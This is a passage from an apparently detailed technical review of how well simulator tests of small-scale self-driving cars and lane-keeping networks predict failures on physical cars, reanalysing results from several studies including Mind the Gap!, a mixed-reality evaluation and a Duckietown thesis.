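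A road can also be too hard for any driver. In the example map, one of the cells with failures has a sharpest curvature of about 0.32, which is a radius of 3.1 metres. An ordinary car whose wheels turn 30 degrees can only manage a radius of 4.3 metres. The car might still stay within 2.2 metres of the centre by starting to turn early, but a network would not learn this from an autopilot that follows the centre line. The check reruns only the network, so it does not show whether the autopilot would also fail on these roads.

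All three simulators also use the same test setup, including flat ground and the same throttle rule. A failure that depends on either would recur in all three, but might not occur on a real road with a different speed controller.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. The search treats a weakness that shows up in only one simulator as an artifact of that simulator, and the disagreement predictor makes it less likely to run the road at all. For example, DAVE-2 with pseudo-real images failed on the single moderate turn only in Donkey, so a search in BeamNG and Udacity would have treated that road as easy. If Donkey is the best model of the physical car, as Biagiola and colleagues assume, that failure is the one most worth knowing about.

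Nobody has yet driven a physical car on MultiSim's failing roads. At one-sixteenth of full size, the 70-metre road would be about 4.4 metres long and fit on a laboratory floor. Its first sharp bend would have a radius of about 26 centimetres. The Donkey Car in Stocco and colleagues' experiments turned its wheels up to 25 degrees either way. If it has the proportions of an ordinary car, its tightest turn has a radius of about 34 centimetres, so it could not follow the centre of that bend exactly. Before blaming the network for a failure, testers would have to know how far the car can deviate.

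## Simulated and physical Donkey Car compared

No one has tried MultiSim's failing roads on a laboratory floor, but researchers have checked other simulated failures there. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues tested three network designs in the Donkey simulator and on the physical Donkey Car, and compared the outcomes of 321 pairs of one-lap drives. *Mind the Gap!* dates from 2021, was revised in 2022, and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2023.

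Every drive takes place on the same 11-metre track, and the researchers make the driving harder by corrupting the camera images. The results therefore show how well a simulator predicts failures caused by corrupted images, but not whether a road that is difficult on one platform is also difficult on the other.

### One track, two platforms

The researchers imported a high-resolution photograph of the physical track into Unity, so the simulated track has the same shape and colours, and the same size relative to the car. They gave the simulated camera the same lens settings, height and frame rate as the real one, and kept the throttle constant on both platforms.

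They then drove 30 laps by hand on each platform and trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately on each set of images, which produced six networks. Each network drove 50 laps on its own platform without leaving the track. Since ordinary driving produced no failures, the researchers could only compare how the cars drove, and they had to corrupt the images to cause failures.

### Estimating the car's position from its camera

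Stocco and colleagues estimated the physical car's distance from the centre line (XTE) with a network trained on simulator images that a CycleGAN had made look like photographs. They recorded 5,362 images, each with the car's exact position, while steering the simulated car around the track at fixed offsets of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 simulator units from the centre line. One unit corresponds to about 11.7 centimetres on the real track.

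To check the estimator, the researchers placed the physical car by hand at the same five distances all around the real track and recorded 6,638 frames. The motor signal was strong enough to start the recording but too weak to move the car. The estimates were off by 2.34 centimetres on average, about 4% of the track's width. The average error was smallest halfway between the centre and the left edge, at 1.58 centimetres, and largest near the outer edge, at 2.98 centimetres.

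That is accurate enough to describe where the car usually drives, but less reliable for deciding whether it has left the track. The outermost test position is 23.4 centimetres from the centre, 2.6 centimetres inside the 26-centimetre limit, and the average error there is larger than that margin. The training images also stop at about ±2 units, whereas a failure requires an estimate beyond 2.22, so the network has to extrapolate to produce such an estimate. The car also stood still during the check. A moving car blurs its images and often points slightly across the track, which probably makes the error larger.

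### Ordinary laps

For the 50 normal laps, the researchers compared steering angles, XTE and the network's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it processes an image. The network processes the same image N times, and its answers y₁ to y_N differ slightly. Their mean ȳ is the steering command and their variance is the uncertainty:

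uncertainty = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

In the simulator N was 64. On the car it was 16, because the car's computer had to handle about 20 images a second.

The steering angles matched for all three designs. Cross-track error (XTE) differed significantly in every case, but the difference was small for DAVE-2, large for Chauffeur and negligible for Epoch. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car, with a negligible difference for DAVE-2, a small one for Chauffeur and a large one for Epoch. Higher uncertainty does not explain the differences in XTE very well, since Epoch had the largest difference in uncertainty but the smallest in XTE.

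Within each platform, the first 25 laps were statistically indistinguishable from the last 25, so ordinary variation from lap to lap does not account for the difference between platforms. Most transfer studies lack such a baseline. A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant, as it was for Epoch's position. Fifty laps yield about 8,000 frames, and a test that treated each frame as a separate observation would detect very small differences.

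Stocco and colleagues expected the steering angles to match because both copies of a design have the same structure and learned to drive around the same track. They point out that without the position estimates, they would have wrongly concluded that driving behaviour transfers well.

The steering comparison is more reliable than the XTE comparison because the steering angles come from the networks on both platforms, while XTE is exact in the simulator and estimated on the car. Estimation errors alone would make the physical car's positions look different. The researchers also found that the car's path was less smooth than the simulated one, with sharper angles and more frequent corrections. If they drew that path from the estimates, some of the roughness may be error. Running the estimator on the simulator's images would have shown how much.

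The smaller N on the car also adds a little noise. The random error of a mean shrinks with the square root of N, so it is twice as large with 16 answers as with 64. At a variance of 0.011, about DAVE-2's median in the simulated tests, the error is about 0.7 degrees of steering on the car and 0.3 degrees in the simulator.

### Corrupted images and the severity score

The researchers used 19 standard image corruptions. Four add noise, five blur the image, four imitate weather such as fog or snow, three change contrast, brightness or colour saturation, and three reduce the resolution or distort the image. Each has five strengths, so three designs give 3 × 19 × 5 = 285 settings. Software applied the corruptions to the camera's images while the car drove, so there was no real fog or snow in the laboratory.

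Another 36 settings used a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed pattern added to the images that pushes the steering to one side. Each of the 321 settings was tested for one lap in the simulator and one on the physical car, for a total of 642 laps.

Stocco and colleagues sort the outcomes into three categories and score them by where on the track the car first went wrong. They divide the track into five sectors, numbered 0 to 4 from the start:

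| Outcome | Severity |
| --- | --- |
| The car completes the lap on the track | 0 |
| It leaves the track, returns and completes the lap | 1 + (5 − sector) |
| It leaves the track and does not return | 10 + (5 − sector) |

A car that briefly leaves the track in the last sector scores 2, and one that leaves it in the first sector and does not recover scores 15. Scores from 7 to 10 never occur, so any failure without recovery is rated much worse than any failure with recovery.

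On this scale, 165 of the 285 corruption settings (58%) had the same severity on both platforms. The physical car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated one in 44 (15%). For the adversarial pattern, 20 of 36 settings (56%) had the same severity on both, 16 (44%) were worse in simulation, and none was worse on the physical car. The paper's summary that nearly 60% of results carry over from simulation to the real world comes from these counts of equal severity.

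This is a strict definition of transfer. If the sectors are about equally long, each is 2.2 metres and takes about 1.6 seconds to cross at top speed. A car that leaves the track just before a sector boundary in simulation and just after it on the physical track gets two different scores, although the same setting made it fail in almost the same place. Two laps on the same platform could easily differ by that much.

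### Failures on both platforms

Most studies of transfer ask only whether the car fails in both places. Stocco and colleagues do not report that count, but it follows approximately from two of their tables by subtraction. One gives the number of successes and failures on each platform. The other gives the outcome on the physical car for each setting that passed in simulation. The tables differ slightly, because one has 88 simulated passes and the other 86, so the results of this calculation could be off by a few settings:

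| Network | Fails on both | Passes on both | Fails only on the car | Fails only in simulation | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAVE-2 | 50 | 21 | 16 | 8 | 75% | 0.45 |
| Chauffeur | 60 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 86% | 0.67 |
| Epoch | 71 | 18 | 1 | 5 | 94% | 0.82 |
| All three | 181 | 61 | 25 | 18 | 85% | 0.63 |

The two platforms agree on about 85% of the settings, with a kappa of 0.63, so chance explains only part of the agreement. In about 77 of the roughly 120 settings with unequal severity, the car failed on both platforms, and only the place or seriousness of the failure differed. Counting unequal severity as a lack of transfer therefore greatly understates how often failures recur on the other platform.

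About 91% of the simulated failures (181 of 199) recurred on the physical car. If the platforms were unrelated, one would expect 72%, the physical car's failure rate across all settings. Simulated passes were less reliable, as the physical car failed in 25 of the 86 settings (29%) where the simulated car had passed. For DAVE-2, the network that withstood corruption best, the physical car failed in 16 of 37 such settings (43%).

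The high agreement for Epoch is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Epoch fails in about three-quarters of the settings on either platform, including nearly every case of noise and simulated weather. A badly corrupted image can make any network lose the track on both platforms, and a mild corruption may have no effect on either. The platforms could agree in such settings even if the simulator were inaccurate. DAVE-2 has more settings between these extremes, and its agreement is the lowest.

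The simulator ranked the three designs correctly. DAVE-2 passed the most corruption settings and Epoch the fewest, both in simulation (38, 32 and 18) and on the floor (29, 27 and 23). *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls the opposite case, where the best system in simulation is not the best on the vehicle, a performance flip. A team that used the simulator only to choose between these designs would have chosen the same one, but it would have overestimated DAVE-2's lead over Epoch, which was 20 settings in simulation and six on the car.

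### Blur and lighting

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corruption causes more failures on the physical car than in simulation. The totals are 206 on the car and 197 in simulation, a difference of only nine across 285 settings. Since 25 settings failed only on the car and 18 failed only in simulation, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The increase in serious failures is larger. Laps on which the car left the track for good rose from 152 in simulation to 191 with the physical car, while laps with a brief excursion fell from 45 to 15. The simulated car recovered from 23% of its failures and the physical car from 7%. If the researchers relied on the position estimates to detect brief excursions, the estimator may have missed some, because it was not trained on images taken that far out. Those laps would count as successes. Missed excursions cannot explain why 39 more laps ended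 with the car off the track.

Adding up the three networks by type of corruption shows where the platforms differ:

| Corruption | Settings | Failures, simulation | Failures, car | No recovery, simulation | No recovery, car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
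| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Blur and the lighting corruptions account for 36 of the physical car's 39 additional laps without recovery. The car failed slightly less often than the simulator for each of the other types. So the simulator was too easy for these two types of corruption and about right for the rest. The increase in lighting failures comes entirely from DAVE-2, which went from 8 in the simulator to 14 on the car, and Chauffeur, which went from 9 to 14. Epoch had 10 on both platforms.

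### The adversarial pattern

The adversarial results show the opposite pattern. DAVE-2 failed in all 12 settings both in simulation and on the physical car. Chauffeur failed in 8 of 12 in simulation and none on the car, and Epoch failed in all 12 in simulation and 10 on the car. In total, 22 of the 32 simulated failures recurred on the car, and no failure occurred only on the car.

Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more than simulated ones, so a fixed pattern affects them less. They conclude that testers can check for such attacks in simulation alone, with a good chance that the results will carry over. This holds for ruling out attacks, because the simulator missed no failure in these 36 settings, but not for finding them, at least with Chauffeur, where every simulated failure was a false alarm. The pattern was also fitted to each network separately, so the simulated and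 physical copies of Chauffeur were attacked with different patterns, and the physical copy's pattern may just have been less effective.

The sample is small, with 12 settings per design, and the paper's numbers contain an error. Epoch is listed with an average severity of 10.8 over eight laps that all ended off the track, but the formula gives each such lap at least 11.

### Latency, friction, battery and light

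Stocco and colleagues propose several causes for the gap but did not test them. Real images are noisier than simulated ones, and the light changes. The car's mechanical parts respond to commands with a delay that the simulator lacks. Friction and battery voltage change the effect of the throttle. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* groups such causes into physics, sensing and the timing of computation, and stresses that they interact when a vehicle has little room for error.

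Experiments on another Donkey Car suggest how much timing matters. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, used a one-tenth-scale version with a steering-only network that took 24 milliseconds to process an image, and made the network wait before sending each command. The car could still drive at the speed of its training laps, about 2 metres a second, when the total delay between taking an image and receiving the command was 49 milliseconds (10 centimetres of travel), but not when it was 74 milliseconds (15 centimetres). The wait also reduced the number of commands per second, so the experiment does not separate the effect of late commands from that of less frequent ones.

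The one-sixteenth-scale car in *Mind the Gap!* processed about 20 images a second, so its computing delay was up to 50 milliseconds. At top speed it travelled 7 centimetres in that time, about 13% of the width of its track. The larger car coped with 10 centimetres, also about 13% of its track's width, and 15 centimetres would be 20%. The cars and tracks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the smaller car probably could not have tolerated much more delay. If so, a network that wavers between two steering angles because its image is blurred would fail sooner on that car than in a simulator that responds at once.

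Tampuu and colleagues attribute some of the delay to inertia and friction. They saw no delay between a gamepad command and the movement of the wheels when they lifted their car off the ground, but they did see one when it drove at speed. A human driver compensates by steering early. The physical copies in *Mind the Gap!* learned from a human driving the real car, so their training data already included a correction for this mechanical delay. The data did not include the network's own processing time, which only arises once the network drives.

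Tampuu and colleagues corrected for the computing delay by pairing each training image with the driver's command from 50 milliseconds later. With the usual delay of 24 milliseconds, this improved the fastest safe lap from 8.5 to 7.4 seconds. When they paired images with commands from 100 milliseconds later, the network steered too early and could not complete a collision-free lap at any speed. A network learns to steer for a particular delay, so a simulator with a different delay tests it on a somewhat different task. Adding the car's measured delay to the simulator would be an easy way to find out how much of the gap it explains.

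Speed has a similar effect. At a fixed throttle, Tampuu and colleagues' car slowed as its battery drained and its motors heated up, so they had to keep raising the throttle to maintain the same lap times. Stocco and colleagues kept the throttle signal fixed, so recharging the battery reduced this slowing but did not eliminate it.

A steering network can be sensitive to such changes. Tampuu and colleagues trained one network on laps of about 24 seconds. It hit no walls in ten laps at that speed, but hit them 10 times when it had to drive laps of about 15 seconds, because it turned too late. A network trained at the higher speed had 2 collisions at that speed and 16 at the lower one, because it turned too early and clipped the inside of the bends. The higher speed was about 60% above the lower one, presumably a much larger difference than a regularly recharged battery would cause. But the result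 shows that a car can fail more often at a lower speed, so a weak battery does not necessarily make driving safer.

A course page of the University of Tartu's Institute of Computer Science, where Tampuu and colleagues worked, describes Donkey Cars as quite sensitive to lighting conditions. This fits the increase in failures with altered brightness, contrast or saturation. The physical images already vary in brightness before the software changes them, so the two effects may add up. If camera noise added to the noise corruptions in the same way, those corruptions should also have caused more failures on the car, but they caused slightly fewer. Noisier images are therefore a poor explanation for the gap as a whole.

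### Using uncertainty to skip physical tests

Physical tests are slow, so Stocco and colleagues tried to predict from the simulated drives which ones a team could skip. They would still run every setting that fails in simulation on the physical car. For the 86 that pass, they looked for signs in the simulated drive that the physical car would fail. Steering angles did not help because they hardly differ between the platforms, and cross-track error (XTE) was also ineffective. In the digital-siblings study, by contrast, large XTE in BeamNG predicted failures in the Donkey simulator well, though the difficulty in that study came from the road.

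Uncertainty did work. For each design the researchers took the median uncertainty as the threshold, 0.01088 in the case of DAVE-2, and ran only the settings above it on the car:

| | Fails on the car | Passes on the car | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty above the median: run on the car | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Uncertainty below the median: skipped | 4 | 40 | 44 |

The method skips 44 of the 86 settings (51%), a share fixed in advance by using the median as the threshold. The more informative result is that it missed only 4 of the 25 failures, whereas skipping 44 settings at random would have missed about 13. The paper reports this loss as 5%, which is 4 of all 86 settings. But all four were among the 21 failures in which the car left the track for good, so the method missed 19% of those.

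Most of the evidence comes from DAVE-2, which accounts for 14 of the 21 failures that the filter caught. The filter caught 6 of Chauffeur's 8 failures, and Epoch had only one failure.

Stocco and colleagues overestimate the hours saved. They estimate about 13 hours, at an average of 5 minutes per physical test, but the 44 tests saved would take only 3.7 hours. Their figures for each design (4.28, 4.17 and 4.39 hours) match what the percentage saved would give for 100 tests per design, instead of the 37, 30 and 19 that the filter considered.

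The claim that uncertainty halves the number of physical tests also applies only to settings that pass in simulation. A team would still run about 200 simulated failures on the car, so the total falls from 285 tests to 241, a 15% reduction. If the team instead accepted the simulated failures without retesting them, since 91% recur on the car, it would run only the 42 settings that passed in simulation with high uncertainty. That would take 3.5 hours instead of nearly 24, but it would misjudge about 22 of the 285 settings (18 false alarms and 4 missed failures). The thresholds come from this same data, so results could be worse on a new network or track.

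### One track and one lap per setting

All the tests use a single track, so the 85% agreement supports using the Donkey simulator as a digital twin for image conditions but not for road shapes. It does not show how well failure rates on different kinds of road match between the twin and the car, a figure also missing from the digital-siblings study.

The car drove each setting only once per platform, so some of the 43 disagreements probably come from chance differences between laps. Each repetition would have taken about 24 hours of physical testing at 5 minutes per lap, so the lack of repeated laps is understandable.

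Differences in weights between the separately trained copies may explain other disagreements, as well as Chauffeur's immunity to the adversarial pattern on the car. With only one copy per design and platform, the study cannot show how much the weights matter.

Using a small car also makes it uncertain what the results mean for road vehicles. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, only one asked whether a small vehicle or robot can stand in for a full-size one. Stocco and colleagues say their findings may hold only partly for other cars and tracks. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) have since compared four ways of testing with a small vehicle, from pure simulation to real driving.

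## Small cars in simulation, in mixed setups and on a real floor

Moving a test from a simulator to a real floor changes the images, the car's motion and the timing at once, so comparing only those two platforms cannot show which change altered the result. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) replaced the virtual parts of the test step by step. They drove a Donkey Car or its virtual copy in four setups and counted how often it left the road or hit an obstacle.

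### What is real in each setup

Software-in-the-loop testing is pure simulation. The Donkey simulator generates the images that the car's camera and depth sensor would produce, the driving system turns them into a command, and the simulator moves a virtual car.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, a real car drives around a room, but its driving system receives simulated images instead of those from the car's camera. Four infrared cameras around the track locate reflective markers on the car 100 times a second. The simulator puts the virtual car in the same position and draws the view from there. The driving system works out a command from that image, the real car carries it out, and the infrared cameras detect the new position.

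Mixed reality uses the same loop, except that the images come from the car's own sensors and the simulator adds only selected objects to them, which in the driving tests were the obstacles. The program lays a virtual obstacle over the camera image. For the depth image, it keeps the smaller of the real and virtual distances at each pixel, because a nearer object hides whatever is behind it. Real-world runs use physical obstacles on the track and no simulator.

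| Setup | Car's motion | Road in the images | Obstacles in the images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure simulation | virtual | virtual | virtual |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | virtual | virtual |
| Mixed reality | real | real | virtual |
| Real world | real | real | real |

In every setup, the driving system ran on the same desktop workstation, which sent commands to the physical car over Wi-Fi about every 50 milliseconds. This makes the setups easier to compare, but even the real-world runs do not reflect the limits of a small onboard computer.

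Other studies use the same names for different combinations. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell from such labels which parts of a test are real. They count 28 studies with a vehicle in the loop on a road and 21 with mixed reality, but only one with a small-scale vehicle in the loop.

### Two driving systems and three scenarios

The main track was a 4-by-4-metre loop in a robotics lab, with five right-hand and two left-hand bends. The other track, in a larger, cluttered room with a different floor colour, had two semicircular bends, narrower lane markings and no centre line. The researchers rebuilt both tracks in the simulator and covered the virtual floors with photographs of the real ones.

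One of the two driving systems is an end-to-end DAVE-2 network, trained to follow the lane and swerve around obstacles on about 180,000 real camera images recorded over 50 laps in the lab. Its training data included no images from the simulator or the second room. The other system is modular and does not use the camera. It finds obstacles by grouping nearby points in the depth data, plans a path around them and follows the path with a conventional controller, using the infrared cameras to track its position. Only the end-to-end system is a lane-keeping network in the usual sense.

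In the easy lab scenario, two obstacles stood on straight stretches shortly after a bend. In the hard one, the first obstacle stood in a bend and the second just after it. The second room had one obstacle on a straight and another partly hidden in a bend. In the lab, the researchers drove each system on the real track at least five times, continuing until it had completed four runs, then did the same number of runs in the other setups. In the second room, they did three runs per setup. They left out vehicle-in-the-loop there because they expected the room to affect mainly perception.

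### Which setups reproduced the real failures

| Driving system and scenario | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
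| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of its 29 runs. Pure simulation reproduced none of these failures, and the five failures it did produce all occurred in a hard scenario that the real car always completed. These false alarms probably occurred because the network had not been given simulator images before the test. In the earlier Donkey Car study, about 91% of simulated failures recurred on the real floor, but there each platform had its own copy of the network and corrupted images caused the failures.

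In the second room, the network completed every simulated run but left the real road every time, on average 37% of the way round. Unfamiliar images do not explain this result. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's static visuals hid how different the real room looked.

They conclude that mixed reality "uniquely replicates" real failures. The counts support this, but the match for the modular system rests on only eight runs per setup. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Two identical platforms with a 50% failure rate would produce the same count in eight runs only about one time in five, so the exact match is partly luck. If vehicle-in-the-loop and the real world had the same failure rate, a gap at least as large as two failures against four would arise about 60% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for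 the end-to-end network in the hard scenario, because five failures out of five against none out of five would be very unlikely if the rates were equal.

In the hard scenario, the modular system had two collisions and two lane departures in both mixed reality and the real world. The researchers report that the collisions happened at the same place in both setups and the lane departures at slightly different places, but their completion figures do not fit this well. The car covered 62% of the lap on average in the real world and 75% in mixed reality. Half the runs in each setup were complete laps, so the failed runs must have ended on average after about 24% of the lap in the real world and 50% in mixed reality. If the collisions happened at the same place, the lane departures came roughly half a lap later in mixed reality.

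The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures happened at a different obstacle and on a different stretch of track from the real ones, so that setup did not reproduce any real failure in the same place.

For lane keeping, much of the agreement between mixed reality and the real world is to be expected, because both use the same physical road. Until an obstacle comes into view, the car, the floor and the images are the same. All three real failures in the second room were lane departures. If the network lost the lane because the room looked strange, it would have done so whether the obstacles were real or virtual. The hard scenario in the lab is a better test of mixed reality, because the network had to swerve around obstacles that existed only in its images, which it did in all five runs.

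### Whether the images or the motion caused the difference

Comparing the setups can separate the effects of simulated motion from those of simulated images. When the researchers replaced the virtual car's motion with a real car's, the end-to-end network still failed all five hard runs. When they also gave it real images of the road, it completed all five. The virtual images were therefore enough to make it fail, even with real motion.

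When the modular system's planner received the exact positions of the obstacles instead of depth-sensor data, the real car completed all eight hard runs. Its earlier failures therefore came from detecting obstacles too late or badly, not from steering. This weakness had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied clean depth images.

Mixed reality produced as many of these failures as the real world, even though its obstacles came from the same simulator. So the failures probably did not depend on how real obstacles reflect light to the depth sensor. Noise in the rest of the depth image or the movement of the real car is a more likely cause, but the study did not test the two separately.

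However, the simulated car moved differently from the real one. The researchers recorded commands from the real car and replayed them in the simulator. With the same steering commands, the real car drove circles with an average radius of 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The reported differences imply a radius of 0.98 metres in both directions for the simulated car. A network would therefore have to steer much harder on the floor than in the simulator to follow the same left-hand bend. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's settings probably came from right turns.

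When both cars followed the same target points, their paths differed by 0.07 metres on a straight and by 0.38 metres on sharp turns. The difference on sharp turns matters for lane keeping because the roads where search programs find failures tend to have sharp bends. It is hard to believe that, in the same straight-line test, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one at an average speed 70% lower.

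According to the study, vehicle-in-the-loop improves the match with the real car's path by more than 90%. This is expected, since a real car carries out the commands in both cases. The small remaining error mostly reflects how accurately the infrared cameras and the simulator reproduce the car's position. In a check with two markers 240 millimetres apart, the average error was 0.4 millimetres, compared with more than 2 centimetres for the camera-based position estimates in the earlier Donkey Car study.

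The image comparison has the same limitation. Structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images, was 0.21 between simulated and real images of obstacles and 0.93 between mixed-reality and real ones. A high score is expected for mixed reality because most of each image is real. The positions of the virtual objects are more informative. The virtual and real outlines overlapped by 90% of their combined area for a single obstacle 1.2 metres ahead, but by only 29% for a pair of obstacles 1.6 metres ahead, placed to the left and right.

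### Predicting the physical car from a cheap simulator

Mixed reality still requires a physical car and a tracked room for every test. A simple simulator would be a much cheaper way to test networks if its results predicted which ones will drive well on the floor. *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, Buitenweg's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with Duckietown, an educational kit with small robots that drive on model roads. Buitenweg trained driving models in CARLA, the detailed town simulator, then tested them in Gym-Duckietown, a much simpler simulator that resembles the model roads, and finally on a physical Duckiebot.

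The models learned by trial and error instead of copying a driver. They controlled only the steering, at constant speed, and after each step received a reward:

reward = 1 − 0.8 · min(d / d_max, 1) − 0.2 · (1 − cos θ) / 2

Here d is the car's sideways distance from the centre of the right-hand lane, d_max is the largest distance allowed, and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the lane. A car that is centred in the lane and points straight along it earns 1 per step. If d exceeds d_max, the car has to start again.

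Buitenweg trained 20 models in CARLA. Some took colour images, some grey ones, and some segmentation masks, which reduce each image to lane, lane marking and background. The models also differed in whether training included random weather, whether the images were cropped, and in the size of one network layer. Each model was scored by the share of laps it completed, with ten laps on the physical robot. These are the results for the models trained in CARLA:

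| Images | Models | Correlation between Gym-Duckietown and the robot | Average gap between Gym-Duckietown and the robot | Average gap between CARLA and the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 8 | 0.80 | 10.6 points | 66.3 points |
| Grey | 8 | 0.41 | 14.9 points | 75.8 points |
| Segmentation masks | 4 | 0.89 | 1.5 points | 47.5 points |

The highest correlation, 0.89 for the four models with segmentation masks, is the weakest evidence because it depends on a single lap. Three of these models completed five of their ten laps on the robot, and the fourth completed six. For the colour models, the correlation is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96, and it falls to 0.53 without the best model. Pooling all 20 models gives a correlation of about 0.76, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The simple simulator seems to be a useful guide, though the pooled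 figure mixes three kinds of models.

Individual predictions can still be badly wrong. One grey-image model that Buitenweg trained directly in Gym-Duckietown for comparison completed 84% of its laps there but only one in ten on the robot. A colour model from CARLA completed only 20% of its laps in the simple simulator but 50% on the robot. Ten laps is also a small sample, so a robot that completes half its laps in the long run could easily complete only three of ten, or seven.

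The CARLA tests could not rank the models because 17 of the 20 completed every lap. The models drove the same loop they had trained on, so the result is weak evidence about what a detailed simulator could predict on new roads. Gym-Duckietown's track also had nearly the same layout as the physical one, an advantage unrelated to the simulator's simplicity. The thesis is therefore better evidence for testing in a simulator that resembles the target than for testing in a simple one.

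All of these numbers measure the transfer of driving skill, not of failures. Buitenweg compared models on the same road, whereas a study of failure transfer runs the same network on different roads. Failures can differ between platforms even when skill scores match exactly. For example, a model that completes half its laps on both may run off at a left-hand bend in the simulator and at a right-hand one on the floor. The thesis comes closest to failure transfer in a remark that one model had trouble with right turns in Gym-Duckietown and failed in a similar way on the robot, but it does not include a count of how often this happened.

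### No generated failing roads on a physical car

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a study in which a small physical car drives program-generated roads that had made a network fail in simulation. The preprints leave out different parts of this experiment. Such a study might still have appeared only in a journal or in conference proceedings.

*A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that comes close to testing a car on a projected road. A projector shows the scenario from above on the floor of a 7-by-3-metre lab, where a 1:10 car drives. But the car takes its sensor data from the Prescan simulator, not from the floor, and it follows a known path instead of steering from camera images. The only scenario is a figure-of-eight track, and the study includes no search for roads that cause failures.

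*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests lane keeping on generated roads, but only in BeamNG. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) uses a small JetRacer car on a physical track of tatami mats with missing lane segments and artificial snow. However, the track is purpose-built, and its difficulty comes mostly from what the camera can see. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a platform that combines simulator-generated scenarios with physical robots, which could in principle be used to test whether lane-keeping failures transfer to small physical vehicles.

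The practical obstacle is laying out the roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues used one track for both lab scenarios because building several by hand was impractical. They recommend taking failures found in pure simulation and replaying them in the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality setups, but they designed their own scenarios by hand instead of taking them from a search.

Virtual lane markings could avoid the building work. The researchers tested how accurately the simulator drew lanes over real camera images while the car drove along the track at five sideways positions. The virtual lines were on average between 1 and 17 pixels from the real ones, with the largest errors on the right. The driving network did not steer by these lines, so it is unknown whether an error of 17 pixels would make it leave its lane.

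Vehicle-in-the-loop may be easier still, since it needs only an empty floor. The simulator can render any generated road while the real car moves. This setup produced false alarms for a network trained on real images, but the networks that Biagiola and Sorokin and their colleagues tested were trained on simulator images. For those networks, vehicle-in-the-loop could test whether a failure found by the search still occurs when a real car, with its uneven steering and delays, carries out the commands. It could not test whether the failure still occurs with real images.

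### What a small car leaves out

A small car can reveal failures that come from late commands, but it is much less likely to reproduce a road car's skid. A 1:16 car driving at 1.4 metres a second covers as many of its own lengths each second as a full-size car at about 80 km/h, so at 20 images a second its network has to react as quickly as it would in the full-size car. Its tyres need much less grip, because dividing both the speed and the radius of a bend by 16 leaves only a sixteenth of the sideways acceleration. Small wheels do slip, and Buitenweg found that slipping and differences in turning radius noticeably affected the robot's driving, but this is weak evidence of how a heavy car behaves on asphalt. Small cars also need far less room. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) fits a junction that would cover 90 by 82.5 metres into 6 by 5.5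 metres at a scale of 1:15, and the parts for each of its vehicles cost about $1,500.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and real tests of a full-size car, though not for lane keeping. They used a Lincoln MKZ running the Apollo driving software at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario in a digital copy of the site. They counted a test as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of the simulations. They then chose seven cases to run on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

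The two cases that were unsafe in simulation were run eight times on the track, and five of those runs were unsafe, including one collision. The five cases that were safe in simulation were run 15 times, and 14 of those runs were safe. The simulation was therefore a good guide to which cases were worth running on the track, but it predicted the outcome of any one run less reliably. One case had a smallest distance of 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres over five track runs. Another was comfortably safe in simulation at 5.9 metres but came within 1.9 metres on the track.

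Some of this variation came from the test equipment. The dummy could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope correctly. Results also varied when the researchers simulated the same case five times, but less than they varied between simulation and track.

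Full-size testing also took far more work than testing a small car in a lab. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day to do about 25 runs.

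## Simulator images made to look real

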